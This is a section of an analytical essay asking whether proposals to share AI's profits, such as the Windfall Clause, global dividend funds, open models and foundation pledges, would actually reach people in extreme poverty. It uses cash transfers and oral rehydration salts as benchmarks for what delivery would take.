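Cash lets poor families buy things they otherwise couldn't afford. It also means donors don't have to decide what each family needs, which they often get wrong. One family can repair a roof while another pays school fees or buys a goat. Families with cash can also get a sick child treated at once, without selling something first.

But cash would probably do little to increase the use of ORS. The richest fifth of households use it only slightly more than the poorest, so even a very large rise in income might add only a few percentage points. Pharmacists would still assume that parents want antibiotics, and parents with more money could buy more of them. Free packets raised use much more in Uganda, and they cost far less than $1,000.

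A family also cannot buy a service that nobody provides. In Kenya, the payments saved the most children in households that lived near a doctor. A mother who lives a day's walk from a hospital can pay for transport, if there is any, but she cannot pay to have a hospital built nearby. Families with more money to spend may in time attract a pharmacy or a private clinic, but they will not attract a vaccine programme or research on a neglected disease, because each family gains too little from these to pay for them alone.

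Someone would also still have to send the cash. Sahoo and colleagues point out that the world spends about seven times as much on alcohol as it would cost to nearly end extreme poverty by the older poverty line. In 2023, rich countries gave 0.21% of world output as foreign aid for all purposes, which is less than the transfers alone would cost, and they have cut aid since. Sahoo and colleagues cite surveys in eleven high-income countries in which most people supported even more redistribution between countries than these transfers would require. But survey respondents don't have to pay for what they support, and none of those countries has made such a transfer.

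## What do AI benefit-sharing proposals offer the poorest, and would it arrive?

Cash could do a great deal for people in extreme poverty, and benefit-sharing proposals try to settle who would send it. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes between benefits that spread passively through markets and benefits that someone shares on purpose. Some plans for deliberate sharing would pay households, while others would lend computing power to universities or publish software for anyone who can run it.

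### Is everyone owed a share?

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology:

1. People have rights to basics such as food and health care. If technology is the best practical way to provide these and governments fail to do so, the duty passes to those who control the technology.
2. People who can do enormous good at a relatively small cost to themselves ought to do it.
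3. Nobody chooses where to be born, yet a child born in Sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a high-income country. Sharing technology would make life chances less unfair.
4. AI developers use knowledge that people all over the world have built up over centuries, and they rely on today's miners, teachers and taxpayers. They owe something in return.
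5. Everyone lives under global economic rules that they did not choose and that often favour rich countries. Those who profit from unjust rules should help to put things right.

Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, whose parent company would be among those expected to share.

Some of the five arguments favour the poorest more than others. The argument from rights gives them the strongest claim, but only until their basic needs are met. The argument from shared knowledge may give them the weakest. If people's claims depend on what they contributed, a programmer whose code helped to train a model is owed more than a subsistence farmer. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody can measure each person's contribution, so the best practical course is to benefit everyone.

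Critics can also accept some of the arguments and reject others. Someone who thinks our only duty to strangers is to leave them alone won't be persuaded by the appeals to generosity and luck, but might still agree that companies should repay people whose work they used.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that "something significant is owed to all", without saying how much. They do not ask for equal shares, and they accept that inventors may deserve more than others. They reject only the idea that inventors may keep all the benefits.

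### Is technology a better gift than money?

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think sharing technology can have advantages over sending money. Official aid often comes with conditions and distortions, and reforming institutions can take decades. Their example is phones, which have helped people in low-income countries earn, learn and cope with emergencies. They add that rich countries are not making the transfers fairness would require, so responsibility increasingly falls on people who control technology.

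This comparison is too favorable to technology, because the alternative is mainly government aid. Cash sent straight to a family's phone avoids most of the conditions, and nearly all of it reaches them. Phones are also an odd example of a gift, since companies sold them for profit.

A $20-a-month chatbot subscription costs $240 a year, which is more than three months' consumption for someone living on $2.50 a day. Few people that poor would choose the subscription over the money. But serving them might cost the company far less. If it cost $5 a year per user, access would be a better gift than $5 in cash for anyone who valued it at more than that, as a nurse or a farmer with a phone easily might.

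Technology has a clearer advantage when families cannot buy the thing themselves, as with research on a neglected disease, or when a small free item does more than a large payment. Free packets of ORS and monsoon forecasts sent by text message are good examples. So Gabriel and Kasirzadeh are right about technology that is delivered free and needs little else to work, which excludes a chatbot for villagers without phones.

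It would not satisfy their own standard either, since they count as a material benefit only what a person is "actually positioned to experience".

Their point about who will act is also weaker than it seems, because a company that can give away technology can usually give away money too.

### What governments could share, and why they might

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three things that countries and companies could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money.

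Resources include computing power, data and training for engineers. Rich governments or AI companies would pay for them, and universities, start-ups and ministries would receive them. Each resource is of little use without the others, because a country can't use a cluster of chips if nobody there can run it. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, add that trained people often leave for countries with better pay and equipment. A poor family would benefit only after several further steps, for example if local engineers built a speech system in its language and a clinic then used it.

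Access could mean free use, subsidies or lower prices in poor countries. Dennis and colleagues calculate that a year of ChatGPT Plus costs at least 20% of average annual income in a low-income country. In January 2025 they knew of no leading developer that charged less in poorer places. OpenAI has since launched a cheaper plan in India for 399 rupees a month, or under $5. A year of that plan would still cost about 5% of average annual income in a low-income country.

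Governments have subsidised access mainly to help their own exporters. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US export bank approved nearly $8 million of financing for foreign purchases of American AI. That is a tiny sum, and buyers normally have to repay such financing.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a more ambitious plan, a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would pool money from member states and development programmes, buy or build AI systems, and distribute them to people whom the market neglects. Local businesses, charities and governments would help it find out what these people need and what stops them using AI. Unlike most access proposals, this one makes the institution responsible for delivery.

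Dennis and colleagues also ask why a powerful state would agree to any of this. It might want to help poor countries grow, or to help them control their own technology. It might also want something for itself:

- It could require other countries to adopt safety standards in return for access.
- It could make rivals less eager to race, because the losers would still get a share.
- It could protect itself by helping others to stop cyberattacks and pandemics.
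- It could win allies and customers.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* develops this case for the United States, as a way to secure international agreements on AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) similarly treats incentives as one of the processes a safety treaty would need.

Self-interest makes sharing more likely, but it also affects who gets the benefits. A state that wants to slow its rivals will make offers to countries that could build advanced AI, and a state that wants customers will look for people with money. The Democratic Republic of Congo can bargain with its cobalt, but many villages in Mozambique have nothing that an AI power needs. Even an excellent safety treaty might therefore do little for the extreme poor.

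Sharing can also backfire. Dennis and colleagues warn that wider access could help people misuse AI, and that moving scarce chips away from the leading developers could delay inventions that would have helped poor countries anyway. A country that comes to depend on shared AI could also suffer badly if the donor withdrew it, a risk that poor countries have good reason to take seriously after the American aid cuts of 2025.

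### A pledge on extreme profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise now to donate part of any extreme future profits. They would sign a binding contract with a "distributor", such as a trust, which would use the money for the common good. The paper defines a windfall as annual profits of at least about 1% of world output, which it calls unlikely but not implausible.

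Asking companies to sign early is clever because signing costs them little while a windfall looks improbable, and it may please staff, customers and governments. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that for these reasons American company law would allow the pledge, even though directors have a duty to serve the company's interests.

Their sample schedule works like income tax bands. A company gives nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a company earns $2.4 trillion before tax:

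1. It gives nothing from the first $120 billion.
2. It gives 1% of the next $1,080 billion, which is $10.8 billion.
3. It gives 20% of the remaining $1,200 billion, which is $240 billion.

The total is about $251 billion, or half of the roughly $500 billion a year that it would take to nearly end extreme poverty with cash. The table gives the results for other levels of profit:

| Yearly profit before tax | Share of world output | Donation | Donation as a share of profit |
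|---|---|---|---|
| $160 billion | 0.13% | $0.4 billion | 0.25% |
| $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion | 0.9% |
| $2.4 trillion | 2% | $251 billion | 10% |
| $3.6 trillion | 3% | $491 billion | 14% |

The first row is roughly what Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned in 2025. The $400 million donation in that row would slightly exceed the yearly cost, at UNICEF's 2021 prices, of the ORS and zinc that the world's children now go without. So even the lowest band could matter to poor people if a company signed and the distributor chose to spend the money on them.

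The schedule raises large sums only if one company earns most of the profits. Three companies that each earned 1% of world output would give $32 billion in total, while one company earning 3% would give $491 billion. If competition split the profits among companies or lowered prices for customers, the clause would raise very little. A company that spent all its income on research and computing power would owe nothing, however valuable its shares became.

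The highest band could also discourage investment. Suppose a project returns 20% a year before tax. If the company gives away half of that and pays a quarter of it in tax, it keeps a return of only 5%. The band would apply only to a company earning more than a tenth of world output, but such a company might be making many of the world's most useful investments.

A bigger doubt is whether a company would keep its promise when that meant giving up large sums. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and said that anything above the cap would go to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap in October 2025, before it had paid the non-profit anything under the arrangement. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, instead received about 26% of the company, a stake then valued at roughly $130 billion.

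That stake could be worth more than the cap would have raised. A contract with an outside distributor would also be harder to cancel than a company's own rules. Still, the closest real example of a windfall pledge ended before it could be tested.

Governments could instead tax the profits, which wouldn't require companies to volunteer. But as O'Keefe and colleagues point out, taxes mainly benefit people in the country that collects them. Dennis and colleagues suggest spending some of the revenue on foreign aid, but note that this would be politically difficult, since only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

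### Public funds and global dividends

Dennis and colleagues describe an international version of an "AI Growth Bond", a public fund through which a group of governments would buy shares in AI companies and their suppliers and distribute the dividends across borders. The fund would grow with those companies, so it could pay out the most if AI produced great wealth and disruption, but it would have less to distribute whenever AI shares fell.

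Somebody would first have to buy or donate the shares. A fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would need $12.5 trillion to distribute $500 billion a year, nearly three times what the chip maker Nvidia was worth at the end of 2025.

Alaska has run a fund of this kind since the 1970s. It invests part of the state's oil income and pays every resident the same amount each year, which was $1,000 in 2025. The dividend is popular, and the people who receive it can vote against politicians who want to cut it. A global fund would lack this protection, because recipients in a country like Niger could not vote against American senators who wanted to cut it.

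Equal payments would also spread the money thinly. If the $251 billion from the example above went to all 8.2 billion people, each would get $31 a year, or about 8 cents a day. If it went only to the 811 million people in extreme poverty, each would get $309 a year, or about 85 cents a day, which would buy more in a poor country than in a rich one. A universal payment avoids having to find out who is poor and may attract more political support, but nine-tenths of the money would go to people above the poverty line.

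### Open models

Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. The developer pays to train the model, and whoever uses it pays to run it. Supporters hope that such models can become digital public goods, a term for open software, data and content that meet certain standards and help countries develop.

*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is harder for AI than for ordinary software. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. A model file fits this definition well, but the computer that runs the model does not, because two people cannot use the same chip at full capacity at the same time.

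Very few AI systems meet the official standard for digital public goods. In a foreword to the study, Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, writes that none has been formally recognised. He says an open licence doesn't by itself provide real access, because the necessary data, computers and expertise are still concentrated in a few places.

Stinckwich and colleagues interviewed experts and surveyed 37 people from several sectors and regions. Respondents in countries less prepared for AI put more weight on free use, local languages and training. The survey is small, but GiveDirectly's users in Rwanda had much the same needs.

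An important advantage of open models for poor countries is that the developer cannot take them back. A health ministry can keep a copy, adapt it to a local language and run it without asking a foreign company's permission. The ministry would still have to test the model, pay for computers and get the tool to patients or nurses. Stinckwich and colleagues therefore recommend shared computing power, local testing, and clear rules about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Running the model as a public service in this way would need a budget, even though the download is free.

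### AI designed for poor countries

Katya Klinova, who works at the UN Secretary-General's innovation lab, argues in an essay for the Windfall Trust that neither money nor access is enough. She advises the trust, a non-profit that works on how to share AI's wealth, and is one of Dennis's co-authors.

She accepts that the world may need to redistribute AI's wealth. But redistribution depends on powerful people continuing to share, and poor people may lose influence as their labour becomes less necessary. Cheap products also have limits, and she points out that many villages with smartphones and mobile internet still have dirt-floored houses and lack sanitation.

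Klinova calls for "pro-development AI", tools that communities in poor countries help design for their own problems. Governments, philanthropists and companies would fund work that the market neglects. For example, today's models are most useful in offices, while many people in low-income countries work in small informal services. She suggests measuring how productive these workers become when they use AI, instead of how well a model answers exam questions.

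Much more capable AI would weaken part of her case, as she recognises. A system that could do almost any task would not need special skills for poor countries, but someone would still have to direct it towards their problems. A system that could discover any drug might be directed towards profitable ones, which drug companies already favour.

Her best advice is to start with the problem and accept that AI will not always be the answer. For diarrhoea, the answer might be free packets of oral rehydration salts and someone to deliver them, which an AI fund may be reluctant to pay for.

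Her list of barriers covers computing power, data, language, cost and regulation thoroughly, but it omits one seen at Penda's clinics in Nairobi, where clinicians saw sound advice and often did not follow it. Involving clinicians in the design might help, but Penda had already redesigned its tool around how its staff worked.

### Promises and payments

Most international action so far has aimed to build capacity, usually by training officials and engineers and improving access to computers and data. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists a UN General Assembly resolution on capacity building and a later report by the Secretary-General on voluntary ways to fund it. In February 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global fund with a target of $3 billion, to which no country has to contribute.

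The main announcements involve very different kinds of money:

| Announcement | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and partners, 2023 | $100 million | AI for development in Africa |
| US Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, 2024 | $100 million | Training and access in developing countries |
| Current AI, launched at the Paris AI summit, 2025 | $400 million at first, with a target of $2.5 billion | AI in the public interest |
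| OpenAI Foundation, 2025 | $25 billion, with no end date | Health research and protection against AI's risks |
| Horizon1000, by the Gates Foundation and OpenAI, 2026 | $50 million by 2028 | AI in 1,000 African clinics |
| Proposed UN fund, 2026 | $3 billion target | Basic AI capacity in developing countries |

These figures are promises and targets, not records of spending. A donor may spread a pledge over several years, include money it had already budgeted, or count free software at its full price. Without the OpenAI Foundation and the targets, the promises total $650 million. Treating every bout of childhood diarrhoea in the world would cost an estimated $1.7 billion a year, so this sum would cover less than five months.

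The OpenAI Foundation is far richer than the others. One of its first large payments, in December 2025, was $40.5 million to 208 non-profits, all in the United States. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on health research, jobs, AI safety and communities. At $1 billion a year, it would need 25 years to spend the $25 billion.

If the foundation could spend 4% of its $130 billion stake each year, it would have $5.2 billion, about three times the cost of treating every bout of childhood diarrhoea. But it would have to turn some of its shares into cash and then choose to spend the money on poor people.

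Horizon1000 is closer to what the poorest people need. It is starting in Rwanda and aims to work in clinics that already see patients, so it does not need a new way to reach them. The $50 million includes technology and technical support as well as cash, and averages $50,000 per clinic.

The $50,000 is far more than the AI itself should cost. The model behind AI Consult cost 4 cents per patient, so a clinic with 10,000 visits a year would spend about $400 on it. Most of the money could therefore go towards computers, internet connections, electronic records and training. If the clinics also lack medicine or specialists, they will need other funding before patients get the full benefit.

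Companies also announce investments that are easy to mistake for benefit sharing. Microsoft said in February 2026 that it was on course to invest $50 billion in the "Global South" by the end of the decade. Such spending can create jobs and improve internet connections, but Microsoft expects to earn it back, mostly from customers who can pay.

Overall, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, conclude that the world still lacks systematic ways to share AI's benefits.

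### Would it reach a household?

The history of ORS suggests four questions about each proposal: whether people will use what it offers, who delivers it, who is accountable for failure, and who pays each year.

| Proposal | Will poor people use it? | Who delivers it? | Who is answerable? | Who pays each year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and training | Only through what others build | Governments, universities and cloud companies | Mostly governments | Donor countries, while it suits them |
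| Free or cheap access to models | Yes, if they have a phone, data and a suitable language | AI companies, over existing networks | Companies, mainly to their owners | Companies or donors |
| Windfall Clause | Yes, if it becomes cash or free goods | A distributor that does not yet exist | The distributor, under its contract | Companies, in years of high profit |
| Public fund or global dividend | Yes, if they can receive payments | Governments or payment companies | The fund's managers | The fund, if its shares do well |
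| Open models | Only through local services | Nobody by default | Nobody by default | Whoever runs the model |
| Pro-development AI | More likely, if they help to design it | Local partners | Whoever runs each project | Donors, often for a few years |

Most of the proposals would deal with governments, companies or institutions first. This is practical, since no global body could run every clinic, but it leaves the hardest part of delivery to others. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders who pay households directly may seem to be taking decisions that belong to the country, but that politicians may divert the money if it goes to the government.

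If a donor gave a poor country $1 billion and 10 million people there lived in extreme poverty, dividing the money equally among them would give each person $100. If the government instead spent 60% on a data centre, 20% on training officials and 20% on rural clinics, the poorest would each get $20 worth of health care, and only if the clinics served nobody else. In either case, the donor could truthfully report that it had shared $1 billion with a poor country.

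Giving people access to a model also doesn't guarantee that they benefit. Suppose a company gave everyone in low-income countries a free medical chatbot. The International Telecommunication Union's 2026 estimate is that 32% of people there use the internet, up from 27% in the 2024 figures that Okolo and Raji cite. If half of the parents who were online asked the chatbot about a child's diarrhoea, and half of those then gave oral rehydration salts (ORS) that they would not otherwise have given, the chatbot would help 8% of sick children. Both halves are made-up assumptions and may be too high. The 32% is too high for the extreme poor, many of whom would also need to use the chatbot by voice because they cannot read well. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 70% of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries cannot read and understand a simple text.

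Poor people are more likely to use cash, and goods that health workers bring to their door. Accountability is weak in almost every proposal. A poor family cannot sue a distant trust, vote out a foundation's board or switch to another donor. Stinckwich and colleagues would require AI providers to give people a way to complain and get redress, and would make renewed funding depend on reported results. People who do not run the programme would have to measure those results. The household surveys that could supply them lost their American funding in 2025, so a serious scheme would also need to pay for measurement.

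Irregular income is easier to deal with. A windfall fund could save its money in good years and spend only the returns. It would need $42.5 billion to produce $1.7 billion a year at a 4% return. The example company's donation of $251 billion in a single year could therefore pay for the treatment of childhood diarrhoea indefinitely and leave most of the money for other things.

### Growth and bargaining power

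Supporters of resource sharing could argue that it should be judged by whether it helps poor countries grow, rather than by what it delivers directly to the poorest people. Most people who escaped extreme poverty did so because their countries' economies grew, and few received a transfer from abroad. A country with its own engineers and computers could start new industries, adapt and regulate foreign AI, and bargain for a better price for it.

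The history of HIV drugs gives this reply some support. India's drug industry, built up over decades, made treatment affordable in countries that could not have made the drugs themselves. A few middle-income countries with strong AI industries might do the same for AI services. But donors still had to pay for the cheaper drugs.

The growth argument is also weaker if AI reduces the value of poor people's labour. Bargaining power belongs primarily to governments, so it helps the poorest only where their government cares about them or has reason to fear them.

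Another objection is that deliberate sharing may be unnecessary. Dennis and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using AI is falling fast. But download counts don't show whether anyone outside cities benefited.

### Paying for delivery from the same source

AI's profits could also pay for delivery, which is the best answer to the delivery problem. A windfall fund could buy oral rehydration salts, hire community health workers and send cash, since it would not have to spend its money on AI. Poor delivery is therefore a reason to budget for delivery rather than an argument against sharing the money.

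The budget would have to be large. In Bauchi, every dollar spent on ORS and zinc came with more than two dollars of other costs. At the same ratio, a company that donated $100 million worth of medicine would need about $220 million more to get it to families. Software should be cheaper to distribute to people who already have phones, and more expensive where the gift has to include phones, electricity and training.

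A new foundation could fund GiveDirectly, Gavi and the Global Fund, which could each do more with more money, instead of building all of this itself. Giving well at a much larger scale is still difficult, because good evidence on cost is scarce and large sums attract fraud. Coefficient Giving, a big American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, took about a decade to reach $1 billion a year in grants.

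Delay also does harm. If $1.7 billion a year would properly treat every child with diarrhoea, and wider use of ORS could save about 170,000 children a year even on the cautious estimate, a foundation that waits three years for better evidence needs to be confident that what it learns will save more than half a million lives.
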